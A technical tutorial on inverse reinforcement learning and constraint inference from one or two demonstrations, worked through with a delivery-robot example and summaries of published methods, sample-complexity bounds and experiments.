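# Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Few Demonstrations, and Learning Constraints without Hand-Crafted Features

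## Deciding whether to infer a reward or a constraint

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses recordings of someone's behaviour to infer the reward they are pursuing. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes down the reward, a number that scores each step of a task, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. IRL is useful when people can do a task well but cannot write down its reward. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used driving as their example. A driver balances speed against following distance, choice of lane and distance from pedestrians. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently but doubted that they could say how much weight each factor should get.

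Constraint inference, also known as inverse constrained reinforcement learning, uses the same recordings to infer which states, actions or whole sequences the person treats as forbidden or limited. Many safety rules have this form. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argued that a car's duty to avoid pedestrians is more naturally a hard constraint, which may never be violated, than a deduction from a score. Someone with one or two recordings of a task has to choose early whether to infer a reward or a constraint, because the choice changes what the learner does in circumstances that the recordings do not cover.

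### A delivery task with two routes

Suppose a robot has to carry a parcel from a loading dock to an office. It can cut through a laboratory, which takes two moves, or go round through a corridor and a lift lobby, which takes three. Delivery earns 12 points and each move subtracts 1, so the laboratory route earns 10 and the corridor route earns 9.

A Markov decision process (MDP) models a task using states, actions, transition probabilities and a reward. Here the states are the five places, and the actions are the moves the robot can make in each place. The transition probabilities are the chances that a move leads to each possible next place. In this building, every move succeeds. Longer tasks usually also need a discount factor γ, a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Both routes here are short, so γ can be 1.

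A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A demonstration is one recorded sequence of states and actions by someone doing the task. A feature is a measured property of a state or action in terms of which a reward or constraint is written. Three features are enough here, and the reward is a weighted sum of them:

reward = 12 × deliveries − 1 × moves + w × laboratory visits

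The engineer who wrote the task had no reason to think about the laboratory and left w at 0.

Now suppose a porter steers the robot once by remote control and takes the corridor. Under the written score, this route earns one point less than the best route. With IRL, the engineer would conclude that the score is incomplete and look for weights that make the corridor the best route; any w below −1 works. With constraint inference, the engineer would keep the score and look for a ban that makes the corridor the best route still allowed, such as a ban on the laboratory.

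### From behaviour to a reward

Control engineers posed the inverse problem first. *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control* (Bellman and Kalaba, 1963) started from an optimal policy and the equations of a system, and in some simple cases recovered the criterion or criteria that the policy optimizes. *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?* (Kalman, 1964) gave the problem its classical form, which is to find all the performance indices for which a given control law is optimal. Kalman solved this problem for linear systems with a single control variable and a quadratic loss, and showed exactly which stable control laws are optimal for some such loss.

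Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extended the problem to MDPs. They characterised the set of all rewards for which a given policy is optimal and derived three algorithms. Two need the whole policy, and the third works from a finite number of demonstrations. Kalman had asked for all such rewards, but the set is large and always includes the useless reward that is zero everywhere. Even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not single out one member of the set, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note. Ng and Russell therefore used a heuristic, choosing a reward that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from other policies.

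Abbeel and Ng avoided the ambiguity by not trying to recover the true reward. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and they defined a policy's feature expectations as the average discounted total of each feature that the policy collects. A policy's value is then the weighted sum of these totals. So a learner whose totals are close to the expert's gets close to the expert's reward whatever the weights are, as long as they are bounded. The porter's totals are one delivery, three moves and no laboratory visits. A robot with the same totals does as well as the porter under any weighting of those three features, including the porter's own.

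Their algorithm for reaching such a match starts with an arbitrary policy. In each round, it finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy collected so far by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, and adds it to the collection. It stops when no weights give the expert a margin above a small tolerance. A person can then choose one policy from the collection, or the program can pick randomly among several at the start of each run.

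In the driving experiment, the algorithm learned each style from one demonstration. One of the two researchers drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, which ranged from careful driving to hitting as many cars as possible, and the algorithm estimated 15 feature totals from each drive. It reproduced every style, though only on a qualitative comparison, since there was no true reward to score the results against, and someone chose each final policy by inspection. The formula in Abbeel and Ng's theorem gives a much larger number, about 19,000 demonstrations for 15 features, with an error of a tenth of the largest possible total and 95 per cent confidence. That number is sufficient but may be much more than necessary. A two-minute drive also contains 1,200 samples of a fairly repetitive activity, which probably average out much as a set of shorter demonstrations would, whereas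 a single trip from dock to office has no such repetition.

### Why copying the actions is not enough

With only one demonstration, the simplest plan is to have the robot copy the porter's actions without inferring a reward or a constraint. In this approach, called behaviour cloning, a program learns a direct mapping from states to actions, much as it would learn to label photographs. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons against it. Small errors take the learner into states that the expert never visited, where it makes further errors, and the copied mapping transfers badly to an environment that works differently. The porter's single run shows what to do in the dock, the corridor and the lobby. If someone wheels the robot into the laboratory, it has no demonstrated action to copy, whereas a robot with a reward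 can still plan a way out.

Abbeel and Ng compared IRL with copying the expert's actions on a simulated grid of 128 by 128 cells, in which 30 per cent of moves failed and sent the agent in a random direction. They divided the grid into 64 regions, gave a few of them positive rewards, and hid the rewards from the learner. Their IRL method approached the expert's performance after a few demonstrations. A program that repeated the expert's action in familiar cells and moved at random elsewhere needed far more. Two other copying programs, which learned one action rule per region, did better than that program at first but never reached the expert's level. The test favoured IRL, since the hidden reward was a weighted sum of the features that Abbeel and Ng had supplied, and the learner had a correct model of the grid. Under those conditions, IRL needed fewer demonstrations because it had to learn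 only a short list of weights rather than an action for each of 16,384 cells.

### The maximum entropy model

Feature matching leaves a gap of its own. If the building had two identical corridors, any split of runs between them would give the same totals, and nothing in Abbeel and Ng's method prefers one split to another. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, closed the gap with a principle from statistics: among all the distributions over trajectories (possible sequences of states and actions) that match the demonstrated totals, choose the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that commits itself to nothing beyond the match. Two identical corridors then get equal probability. In general the distribution takes an exponential form, which Scobee and Sastry write with an explicit parameter β:

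P(trajectory) = exp(β × reward of the trajectory) / Z

Here Z is the sum of the same exponential over all trajectories the task allows, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The formula holds when actions have deterministic outcomes. When outcomes are random, Ziebart and colleagues multiply by the transition probabilities, which gives an approximation that assumes the randomness has little effect on behaviour.

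The rationality parameter β measures how closely the demonstrator optimises the reward. At β = 0 every trajectory is equally likely, and as β grows the demonstrator approaches a perfect optimiser. If the two delivery routes are the only trajectories, a porter who follows the written score at β = 1 uses the laboratory in 73 per cent of runs and the corridor in 27 per cent. At β = 5 the porter uses the corridor about once in 150 runs. One run through the corridor is therefore strong evidence that the score omits something if β = 5, but not if β = 1. With a single demonstration, much of the inference depends on the value of β, and the demonstration provides little evidence about that value.

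Ziebart and colleagues learn the weights by maximising the probability of the demonstrations. The slope for each weight is the feature's total in the demonstrations minus its expected total under the current model. If the porter visits the laboratory less often than the model predicts, the laboratory's weight goes down. Learning stops when the totals agree.

They tried the method on the routes of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, using a road network of more than 300,000 segments and 22 features such as road type and kind of turn. They trained the model on roughly 1,850 trips and tested it on 7,403 others. On average, the route it rated most likely shared 78.8 per cent of its distance with the driver's route. The figure was 72.4 per cent for a model that assumed drivers take the fastest route, and 77.7 per cent for the best rival IRL method. The model's lasting importance lies more in its formula,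 which gives a probability for any demonstration under any proposed reward or constraint, than in this small gain.

### A penalty and a ban

To state a constraint precisely, researchers add a second number to each step of the MDP, a cost c that is separate from the reward, and a limit ε. The result is a constrained MDP:

maximise the expected total reward, subject to expected total cost ≤ ε

Costs are usually zero or positive. In that case, setting ε to 0 makes the constraint hard, meaning that no trajectory the policy can produce may incur any cost. A larger ε makes the constraint soft, meaning that some runs may exceed the limit as long as the average over runs does not. For example, if a laboratory visit has a cost of 1, the robot may never enter when ε = 0, but may enter in one run out of ten when ε = 0.1. Some researchers also use "soft constraint" for a condition that may be violated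 in exchange for a penalty.

Liu and colleagues use a two-path example to show why a learned reward and a learned constraint differ even when both fit the demonstrations perfectly. In the delivery task, which uses the same numbers, the short path through the laboratory earns 10 and the corridor earns 9, but the demonstrator takes the corridor. One learner infers a penalty of 2 for entering the laboratory, which lowers the short path's value to 8. Another infers that the laboratory is banned. If repairs then slow the corridor so that it earns only 7, the first learner will switch to the short path, while the second will keep using the corridor.

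| Situation | Explanation learned | Laboratory route | Corridor route | Route taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As demonstrated | Penalty of 2 | 8 | 9 | Corridor |
| As demonstrated | Ban | Not available | 9 | Corridor |
| During repairs | Penalty of 2 | 8 | 7 | Laboratory |
| During repairs | Ban | Not available | 7 | Corridor |

Outweighing a larger penalty takes a larger change in the rewards, but for every finite penalty the learner might choose, some change is large enough. Liu and colleagues state the example for any penalty of 1 + η, where η > 0. The short path is then worth 9 − η, so the penalised agent takes it if the other path's value falls to 9 − 2η.

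The size of the penalty is also a weaker finding than it looks. Suppose the learner uses the maximum entropy model with β = 1, takes the other weights as given, and fits only the weight on laboratory visits. The porter makes no visits, but the expected number under the model is always slightly above zero because every open route has some probability. The slope is therefore always negative, and the penalty grows without limit. In practice researchers prevent this with a regulariser, a term that lowers the learner's score for large weights. If it subtracts 0.2 per unit of weight, the penalty settles at about 2.4, and during the repairs the laboratory is again the better route (7.6 against 7). If it subtracts 0.01, the penalty settles at about 5.6 and the corridor stays ahead. The demonstration is the same in both cases, so whether the robot goes through the laboratory depends on the regulariser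 setting.

Before any repairs, a robot that acts with the noise of the maximum entropy model at β = 1 still goes through the laboratory in 27 per cent of runs when the penalty is 2. A ban removes the laboratory route from the sum Z, so its probability is zero. This is the main reason to use a hard constraint for a rule about pedestrians or live wires.

Soft constraints are closer to penalties than the vocabulary suggests. In any one environment, an agent that maximises reward under a cost limit behaves like an agent that maximises reward minus λ times the cost, where the Lagrange multiplier λ is the penalty per unit of cost at which the limit just holds. If the robot may enter the laboratory in one run out of ten, the matching λ at the original scores is 1, the difference between the two routes. During the repairs, the difference and λ both rise to 3, although the limit is unchanged. A learner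 that stored only λ would therefore carry the wrong value into the new situation. Liu and colleagues make a related point about work by Hugessen and colleagues (2024), who explored whether ordinary IRL could recover reward minus λ times cost without constrained optimisation. This shortcut makes training more stable, but separating out the cost afterwards requires the right λ, and finding it means solving the constrained problem.

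The ban may still be the wrong explanation. Perhaps the porter avoided the laboratory because its doors are heavy. Then the penalty is correct, the porter too would cut through during the repairs, and the banned robot loses a point on every trip. If the corridor closes altogether, the banned robot cannot deliver at all, while the penalised one arrives with a score of 8. Real rules can also change with circumstances. Liu and colleagues' example is a motorway merge, where the safe gap between cars shrinks in slow, dense traffic and widens in bad weather. A fixed minimum gap learned in one of these conditions would be wrong in the other. The ban and the penalty are two guesses about what stays constant, and one trip down the corridor fits both. The choice between them should depend on why people avoid the laboratory and how serious each mistake would be. If a wrongful entry could injure someone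 and a needless detour takes a minute, the ban is the better guess even for a person who is unsure of it.

### What each choice requires

Inferring a reward with the methods above requires a model of the task without its reward, a list of features that covers what the demonstrator cared about, and an assumption about how close to optimal the demonstrator's behaviour is. Inferring a constraint usually requires knowing the reward as well. Liu and colleagues explain that many combinations of reward and constraint fit the same demonstrations, so researchers fix the reward and infer only the constraint. The corridor trip is evidence of a ban only because we know that each move costs a point. Without that information, the trip could equally be explained by the porter enjoying the lobby. Some methods learn the reward and the constraint together, so they face the full ambiguity between the two.

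Scobee and Sastry start from a nominal model, which is a model of the task with a known reward and no inferred constraints. They describe two ways to get one. The first is to use a generic model with a simple objective, such as minimizing time or energy. For example, a generic model of cars might include speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². If a particular car can only accelerate at 4 m/s² and its road has a speed limit of 100 km/h, the inferred constraints would cover both limits. The second is to use a baseline recorded from the same system before the constraint existed. Scobee and Sastry used ordinary IRL to learn a reward from people walking through an empty space, then held that reward fixed and used later walks to detect a new obstacle. The baseline method needs an extra set of demonstrations, which a person with only one or two does not have. For that person, constraint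 inference makes sense mainly when the reward is easy to write by hand and what is missing is a prohibition. If the trade-offs in the reward are unknown, as in Abbeel and Ng's account of driving, there is no reward to hold fixed and IRL is the place to start.

A reward written by hand also needs the right scale. Scobee and Sastry drop β from their formulas by assuming that the reward already includes it. This is mathematically harmless but easy to get wrong in practice. If the two delivery routes score 100 and 90 instead of 10 and 9, their order stays the same, but the chance that an unconstrained porter takes the corridor falls from 27 per cent to about 1 in 22,000, and a mildly surprising trip becomes near-proof of a ban. Choosing the reward's units therefore also sets β, and a sensible check is to ask how often the demonstrator would take the second-best route for no particular reason.

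## Judging what one or two demonstrations can settle

One trip down the corridor can leave an engineer unsure about the reward for two reasons. Some rewards produce exactly the same behaviour in a given building, so no number of trips there would distinguish them. Researchers call this a lack of identifiability. Other rewards would produce different behaviour, but a single trip happens not to show the difference, which is ordinary error from having little data. Another trip down the same corridor helps only with the second problem, so it is worth working out the source of the doubt before asking the porter for more.

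### Rewards that behaviour cannot separate

A smaller delivery task has three states: the loading dock, a reception desk and the office, where the task ends. From the dock, the porter can go straight to the office or stop at reception, where a clerk scans the parcel before the porter takes it to the office. The true reward is 5 for going straight to the office, 0 for going to reception and 10 for going from reception to the office. With a discount factor of 0.9, the reception route is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the direct route is worth 5, so the porter goes to reception.

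The reward that is zero everywhere explains this choice, as it explains any behaviour, because both routes are then worth 0. A learner can easily discard it, since an agent pursuing it would have no reason to do anything in particular. Potential-based shaping produces alternatives that are much harder to spot. Pick any number Φ, the potential, for each state, with 0 for the state where the task ends, and change the reward of every move:

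shaped reward = reward + γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

With a potential of 10 for reception and 0 for the dock, the numbers come out as follows.

| Move or route | True reward | Zero reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dock to reception | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Reception to office, with scan | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Dock straight to office | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Value of the reception route | 9 | 0 | 9 |
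| Value of the direct route | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The routes keep their values because the potential of reception cancels out. The porter gains γ × Φ on entering reception and loses Φ one step later, which discounting reduces to γ × Φ. Only the potential of the starting state can remain, and every route from the dock shares it, so the ranking of routes is the same for any potentials. This also holds when moves have random outcomes, because the potentials cancel on average.

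The true reward gives credit for the scan, while the shaped one gives credit for walking to reception and none for the scan. No recording made in this building could show which is right. Since the potentials can be any numbers, there are infinitely many such alternatives, so Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, seek any reward whose best policy performs as well as the teacher's, rather than the exact reward.

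That is enough as long as the robot stays in the same building under the same conditions. But suppose reception closes in the afternoon, and a robot that sets out for it ends up at the office with no scan. Under the true reward, setting out for reception is now worth 0 and the direct route 5. A robot that learned the shaped numbers still expects 9 for setting out for reception, so it takes the wrong route every afternoon. An engineer who knew the potentials could correct the numbers for the new destination, but a learner has only the sums in the table.

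A demonstration recorded in the afternoon would expose the mistake, because the porter would go straight to the office. Demonstrations under different dynamics (different transition probabilities) separate rewards that agree in one environment and disagree in another. How much they narrow down the reward depends on how much the learner knows about the porter's choices. Suppose the porter follows the maximum entropy model with β = 1, and the learner knows the long-run frequencies. The porter goes to reception in 98.2 per cent of morning runs and 0.7 per cent of afternoon runs. The log odds are 4 and −5, and under this model they equal the differences in value between the two routes. Losing the scan lowered the difference by 9, so the scan is worth 9 / 0.9 = 10. The only remaining unknown is a constant added to both moves from the dock. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved more generally that, for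 noisy demonstrators, sufficiently different environments determine the reward up to a constant.

One morning run and one afternoon run contain much less information. They show which route the porter preferred on each occasion but not by how much, and a reward of zero everywhere still fits both. But someone who can collect only two demonstrations will usually learn more from one in each condition than from two in the morning.

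### How many demonstrations the theory requires

For the error that comes from little data, Abbeel and Ng proved a bound. To do nearly as well as the expert, it is enough to have m demonstrations, where

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k / δ)

Here k is the number of features, ε is the loss in total reward the user will accept, and δ is the acceptable risk of losing more than ε. Abbeel and Ng scale every feature to lie between 0 and 1 and limit the weights so that no policy can earn a total reward above 1/(1 − γ). The product ε(1 − γ) is therefore the acceptable loss as a fraction of the largest possible total.

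The formula has the form given by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent, bounded samples. The learner estimates each feature total by averaging over demonstrations, and the error of an average shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of their number. Halving the acceptable loss therefore requires four times as many demonstrations. The factor k appears because Abbeel and Ng's proof bounds the combined error over all the features.

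*A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (Syed and Schapire, 2007) gives a bound that grows only with the logarithm of k. It treats learning as a game in which the learner picks a policy and an opponent picks the weights that make that policy look worst against the expert. If planning is exact and the recordings are long enough, the condition is m ≥ 18 / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k / δ). The table compares the bounds for a loss of a tenth of the largest total and 95 per cent confidence.

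| Features | Abbeel and Ng | Syed and Schapire |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2,900 | 8,600 |
| 15 | 19,200 | 11,500 |
| 64 | 100,500 | 14,100 |

The comparison is rough because Syed and Schapire scale the features differently and assume that the user knows whether each one is good or bad. Dropping that assumption about doubles the number of features, which raises the count only slightly because the count depends on the logarithm of that number. Syed and Schapire believe that the better count also holds for Abbeel and Ng's algorithm.

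Neither bound helps with one demonstration. With m = 1 and k = 3, Abbeel and Ng's formula allows a loss of more than five times the largest total, so it guarantees nothing. It takes 29 demonstrations to bring the bound below the largest total.

In practice people often need far fewer demonstrations than the bounds require, mainly because the bounds have to cover the worst case. Hoeffding's inequality allows for feature totals that jump between their extremes from one run to the next. A porter who always takes the same corridor, in a building where every move succeeds, produces the same totals every time, so a single run measures them exactly. The learner also doesn't need exact weights to get the behaviour right. In the first delivery task, any laboratory weight below −1 sends the robot down the corridor, so a large error in that weight may not change the route. Abbeel and Ng's grid experiment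 had 64 features, for which the formula gives about 100,000 demonstrations, yet their method came close to the expert after a few.

Outside knowledge can also replace data. Syed and Schapire's learner takes as given which features are good, so it can sometimes do better than the expert. Even without demonstrations, it can find the policy that does best under the least favourable weights.

Counting the decisions inside a demonstration, rather than the demonstrations, overestimates the evidence because neighbouring decisions are rarely independent. If each of the 1,200 samples in one of Abbeel and Ng's drives depended on the one before it with a correlation of 0.99, together they would estimate an average about as well as six independent samples. The true correlation depends on the driving, but a car in the left lane will very probably still be there a tenth of a second later.

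Coverage is a worse problem than correlation, because a longer recording of the same route doesn't improve it. The porter's corridor trip had three moves, and only the one at the dock involved a real alternative. A learner that infers constraints from such a trip may also treat places as forbidden when the porter just had no reason to visit them.

### Demonstrations chosen to teach

Brown and Niekum worked out how much a demonstration can reveal when someone picks it for that purpose. They assume that the demonstrator is optimal and that the reward is a weighted sum of features. Each demonstrated action a in a state s then gives one inequality for every action b that the demonstrator could have taken instead:

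w · (μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0

Here w is the list of weights, and μ(s, a) is the list of expected feature totals after taking a in s and acting optimally from then on. Each inequality divides the space of possible weights with a flat boundary and rules out everything on one side. In the first delivery task, the porter's choice of the corridor gives w ≤ −1 for the laboratory weight.

Repeating the trip a hundred times gives the same inequality each time. Suppose the porter's real weight is −6 and the porter wants to teach it. The porter could set up barriers that lengthen the corridor route to seven moves and still take it, which shows that w ≤ −5. If the corridor route took nine moves, the porter would go through the laboratory, which shows that w ≥ −7. Together, these two well-chosen runs show that the weight is between −7 and −5, and the second also rules out a ban.

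Brown and Niekum's teacher works in one fixed environment and chooses where the demonstration starts. Their smallest example is a grid of six cells, some white and some grey, with a goal in the upper left corner. One demonstration shows that neither colour is rewarding and that grey is no better than white, but the two could still be equally bad. A demonstration from the top right corner, where the best route avoids the grey cell, would have given as much information as the demonstrator's entire policy.

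To find the smallest set of such demonstrations, Brown and Niekum treat the task as a set cover problem, which means choosing the fewest sets from a collection that together contain every item on a list. Here the items are the inequalities that define all the rewards for which the teacher's policy is optimal, and each possible demonstration is a set containing the inequalities it reveals. The program first computes the optimal policy and its feature totals. It then lists the inequalities, uses linear programming to remove those that the others imply, and generates candidate demonstrations from every starting state. Finally, it repeatedly picks the candidate that covers the most remaining inequalities. Brown and Niekum prove that this greedy choice has an approximation factor of 1 − 1/e, about 0.63, if the demonstrations contain no errors.

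They tested it on 20 random grids of 81 cells with eight features, using demonstrations of a single decision each. It chose 17 decisions on average, and a learner that saw only those picked a wrong action in 0.7 per cent of cells. An earlier method by Cakmak and Lopes chooses demonstrations that shrink the volume of the set of rewards consistent with them. In its most careful setting, it stopped after about eight decisions, and the learner was wrong in 19 per cent of cells. One reason is that showing two equally good actions in the same state forces an exact equality between weights. The remaining rewards then lie on a flat surface with no volume, so the method stops even though those rewards may still be very different from each other.

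Seventeen decisions for 81 cells is encouraging, but only a teacher who already knows the reward can compute which 17. A learner that chooses its own questions would need roughly 17 or more.

Someone who records a porter on an ordinary shift should expect less than this. Brown and Niekum cite experiments by Ho and colleagues in which people demonstrated a task differently when teaching it than when simply doing it. A learner that assumes it is being taught can exploit this difference. In the example above, an ordinary learner can infer only that w ≤ −5 from the porter's seven-move corridor route. One that assumes the porter chose that length to teach can also infer that w is probably not far below −5, since a teacher with a much lower weight would have chosen a longer route.

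Brown and Niekum built this reasoning into a Bayesian learner, which compares the actual demonstrations with those a good teacher would have given under each candidate reward. On a simulated ball-sorting task with 50 random rewards, it learned faster than the standard version from well-chosen demonstrations. The setting λ represents confidence that the demonstrator was teaching, and at λ = 0 the method is ordinary Bayesian IRL. The safe value is 0 for a recording that someone just happened to make. If repairs had lengthened the corridor that day, we could infer nothing about the porter's intentions from the choice of seven moves.

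The order of demonstrations can matter too, though much less when there are only one or two. In *Interaction-limited Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Troussard, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2020) gave a learner 100 demonstrations, once each. On one grid, showing the high-reward demonstrations first cut the final error in feature totals from 0.053 to 0.029. Ordering helps a learner that updates after each demonstration and doesn't revisit earlier ones. With two recordings, it is easier to process both together.

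### Matching a demonstration without learning its reward

Several robots and simulated bodies have performed very well after a single demonstration, which seems to contradict this caution. In an early case, *RIDM* (Pavse, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) applied reinforced inverse dynamics modelling to demonstrations that contained states but no actions. A small controller takes the robot's current state and the demonstrator's next state, and chooses an action that should lead from one to the other. The program then adjusts the controller to maximize the robot's reward.

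Pavse and colleagues gave their method one demonstration from each of two rival teams in a simulated football league. The learned walks reached 0.81 and 0.89 metres per second, against 0.69 and 0.70 for the demonstrators, and the learned kicks travelled 24 and 16 metres, against 17 and 10. On a reaching task with a real robot arm, the method scored −11.9, while the arm's standard controller scored −36.6 and the expert −5.6. But the researchers supplied the rewards themselves, and the football teams had not been pursuing the rewards on which the robot outperformed them. The demonstrations guided the search, and the method inferred nothing about what the demonstrators wanted.

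In *Expert Proximity as Surrogate Rewards for Single Demonstration Imitation Learning*, Chiang, Lan and colleagues (2024) trained agents without the true reward. Their method, TDIL, trains a classifier to recognise whether one state can lead to another in a single step. It rewards the agent for reaching states that are one step away from a demonstrated state, and combines this with a standard imitation reward. This encourages an agent that strays from the demonstrated path to return to it. In one version, with one demonstration per task and three million training steps, the agents scored slightly above the expert on all five simulated bodies.

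| Simulated body | Copying the actions | TDIL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 211 | 15,624 | 15,251 |
| Hopper | 507 | 4,115 | 4,114 |
| Ant | 990 | 6,837 | 6,561 |
| Humanoid | 429 | 6,302 | 5,855 |
| Walker2d | 299 | 6,334 | 6,123 |

These scores come from the best point in each training run, which Chiang and colleagues picked using the true reward. When they picked it using only their own reward, performance fell by 2 to 4 per cent on average, so the result does not depend on using the true reward for this choice. But one demonstration was enough only because the agent could try things out millions of times and learn for itself how its body moves.

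Matching the expert's score still does not show that the agent recovered the expert's reward. TDIL's reward measures closeness to the demonstrated states, whatever the expert's reason for visiting them. In the delivery task, a robot rewarded for staying close to the porter's path would take the corridor and deliver the parcel perfectly. If the parcel were meant for a different office, the robot would still go to the old one. Chiang and colleagues describe this limit. They tested TDIL on a door-opening task with a robotic hand, where it succeeded every time, but left out the other tasks in the same collection because their goals change from run to run. A single demonstration has only one goal, so an agent cannot learn from it how to act when the goal changes.

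A high score in the demonstrated setting is good evidence that the robot can do the task there. To get evidence about the reward, an engineer has to change something the demonstrator would respond to, such as the destination or the length of a route, and see whether the robot responds the same way.

### Demonstrators who are not optimal

The inequalities above also assume that the porter made no mistakes. One way to relax this is to keep every reward that fits the behaviour instead of choosing one. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe this line of work, which estimates the whole set of feasible rewards, meaning all those compatible with what the expert did. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, extended the idea to groups of demonstrators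 who are all imperfect. The user declares a limit εₖ on how far demonstrator k falls short, and a reward r stays in the set only if

(best possible value under r) − (value of demonstrator k's behaviour under r) ≤ εₖ

holds for every demonstrator. In the first delivery task, a corridor trip by a porter who may lose up to ε points gives w ≤ ε − 1. A perfect porter therefore shows that a laboratory visit costs at least 1 point. If the porter may lose a whole point per trip, the visit may cost nothing. If the porter may lose two, the laboratory could even be worth a point. A single demonstration therefore settles very little until someone can say how good the demonstrator is.

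Adding a demonstrator either shrinks the set or leaves it unchanged. Kim and colleagues prove that the set shrinks if the new demonstrator has a low enough limit and spends enough time on state-action pairs that no earlier demonstrator visited. They scale rewards so that the values over all state-action pairs sum to 1. If the earlier demonstrators covered 20 pairs and the new one spends 30 per cent of the time on other pairs, the set shrinks for any limit below 0.3 / 20 = 0.015.

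More surprisingly, they show that a group of demonstrators can identify rewards that make the best behaviour optimal even when no member comes close to it. Some demonstrator's inequality has to exclude each seriously wrong reward, which requires broad coverage and declared limits close to the real shortfalls. Limits that are too loose let wrong rewards through, but setting them below the real shortfalls can exclude the true reward.

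The main experiment used a grid of 400 cells with 20 portals. Each demonstrator knew how to use one portal and ignored the rest. Kim and colleagues measured how far the truly best behaviour fell short of optimal under the learned reward, so lower is better. This shortfall dropped from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with 20. A maximum entropy learner improved only from 0.564 to 0.550, because it assigns high reward to whatever the demonstrators do often, including their shared mistakes. In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues trained a small language model to score chains of calculator calls, using demonstrators who each understood one of five tools. The model ranked the correct chain above a nearly correct one in 64 per cent of cases with one demonstrator and in 75 per cent with all five.

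Kim and colleagues' scaling excludes the zero reward but does not remove the old ambiguity, because the set always contains a reward that is equal everywhere and just as useless. They therefore choose the reward that most favours the demonstrators over a deliberately poor policy, such as random movement, and the user must defend this further assumption. In the grid experiment, "one demonstrator" means 100 recorded runs of 40 steps each, so 20 demonstrators supplied 2,000 runs. Someone with one run from each of two porters can still write down both inequalities, but must know the porters to set the limits. When the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous ones and tightening them while checking the results on separate data, which someone with only two recordings does not have.

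## Inferring a constraint when the reward is known

If the porter could have earned more reward by going through the laboratory but took the corridor instead, a constraint may forbid the laboratory route. This inference assumes that we know the reward and that the porter usually picks good routes. It also assumes that the porter knew about the short cut, because a new porter who had never noticed the laboratory door would also take the corridor.

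### Better routes as proof of a constraint

*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) assumes that the demonstrator takes the lowest-cost trajectory that breaks no rule, so any trajectory with a lower cost must break one. The paper uses costs instead of rewards, so the laboratory route has a cost of 2 and the corridor route has a cost of 3. Suppose the building also has a route through a yard, which takes four moves and has a cost of 4. The porter's corridor trip shows that the laboratory route breaks a rule, but not whether the yard route does, because a sensible porter would avoid the yard anyway.

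When a building has only three routes, the higher-reward ones can be listed, but a car crossing open ground has infinitely many, so Chou and colleagues sample them with a procedure called hit-and-run. It starts from one higher-reward trajectory, changes it by a random distance in a random direction without leaving the set of higher-reward trajectories, and repeats. In the long run, every trajectory in the set is equally likely to be sampled. Each sample must also obey what the user already knows about the task, including how the vehicle moves, its control limits, and where the trip starts and ends.

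The next step is to find a map of unsafe places that fits both the demonstrations and the samples. Chou and colleagues divide the space into cells and give each cell z a value O(z), which is 1 if the cell is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. An integer program, which is a search over whole-number values, then looks for a map that satisfies two kinds of condition:

for each demonstration: the sum of O(z) over the cells it visits = 0

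for each cheaper trajectory: the sum of O(z) over the cells it visits ≥ 1

In the delivery task, the corridor trip shows that the dock, corridor, lobby and office are safe. The shortcut visits the dock, laboratory and office, so the laboratory must be the unsafe cell. If the shortcut had passed through two rooms that the corridor trip did not visit, the program could conclude only that at least one of them was unsafe.

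A sampled trajectory through ten unfamiliar cells is weak evidence because it rules out only the maps in which all ten are safe, about one in a thousand. A trajectory that differs from the demonstration in a single cell rules out half of the maps. Chou and colleagues therefore sample short segments and leave the rest of the demonstration unchanged. They can sample each segment on its own when the total cost is a sum of step costs, because a cheaper segment then always makes the whole trajectory cheaper.

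Many consistent maps usually remain. To find the cells that must be unsafe, the program takes each undecided cell in turn, marks it safe, and searches for a map that is still consistent. If there is none, the cell is unsafe in every consistent map, and Chou and colleagues count it as guaranteed unsafe.

They measured how far this narrows down the possible maps on a 25-cell grid with a U-shaped unsafe region. There are 2²⁵ (about 34 million) possible maps before any demonstration, and the table shows how many remain.

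| Evidence used | 1 demonstration | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells the demonstrator visited | 262,144 | 4,096 | 1,024 | 256 |
| Visited cells and cheaper routes | 11,648 | 48 | 12 | 3 |

Two demonstrations with the shorter routes narrowed the possibilities further than four without them, but still left 48 possible maps. No further demonstration could separate the last three, because the reward in this test depended on path length and no task on the grid has a shorter route that passes through only one of the two cells still in doubt.

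### How much of the unsafe region a demonstration can guarantee

Chou and colleagues proved that the guaranteed region extends at most one step into the true unsafe region. The learner can identify an individual state as unsafe only if every other state on the higher-reward trajectory is known to be safe. The state just before it is then safe, so the unsafe state is within one step of a safe one. With continuous motion, the steps become infinitely small, and the learner can identify only the boundary of the unsafe region.

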